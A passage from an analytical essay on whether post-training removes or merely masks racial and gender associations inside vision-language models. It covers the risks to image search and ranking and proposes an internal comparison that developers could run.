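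The internal measurements suggest masking, at least for gender. The associations in Qwen2-VL-7B looked much the same before and after post-training, but they would have changed if post-training had removed them. Marin-Llobet and colleagues connect this with a 2019 finding by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg that methods for removing gender bias from lists of numbers representing words mostly covered it up. However, the study compared the model's internals before and after post-training, not its answers. It is reasonable to assume that post-training taught the model to write "the person", but the study would be stronger if the researchers had also put the open question to the earlier version.

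Removing these associations completely might not be desirable anyway. A model with no information about the comparison between Black people and apes can't recognise a racist cartoon that uses it, and has no basis for being careful with a blurred photo. Encoding the fact that most babysitters are women isn't prejudice. The harm comes when the model applies such associations to a stranger in a picture.

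Masking is a serious weakness when other software uses the model's internal numbers directly, as in image search, ranking and automated screening. Post-training that changes only what a model writes gives little protection in these uses. A photo search that compares these numbers to match pictures to the word "criminal" could return Black men more often, even though the same model would refuse to say who in a picture looks like a criminal.

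Companies now handle these harms with preference training and rules of behaviour, the methods they use to align models generally. The success of these methods doesn't show that the harms are alignment failures, because a fix can work without anyone knowing the cause, as Panda and colleagues' corrective instruction did. It is no better evidence about the cause than the success of blocking a label was.

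OpenAI's own categories don't settle the question either. The Model Spec separates "misaligned goals", such as deleting all the files when asked to clean up a desktop, from "execution errors", in which the model understands the task but makes a mistake. It lists inaccurate and damaging information about a person under execution errors. By that scheme, calling a woman a gorilla would usually be an execution error, even though OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec as part of aligning them.

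Alignment work also includes changes to the training data. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment partly to the composition of its pretraining data and partly to how the company graded answers in later training. That improvement was in areas such as respecting security limits, not describing people, but the same approach could apply to captions. Ziems and colleagues argue more generally that developers should address human values at every stage, not only in a "cursory post-training stage".

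No one has published a comparison like the Qwen2-VL-7B one for the associations that made the older classifiers notorious. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could run it on their own models, using portraits of people of different races and words connected with crime and animals. If the associations weakened inside the model after post-training, that would be evidence that post-training removes them. If only the answers changed, post-training would be masking what the model had learned from the data.
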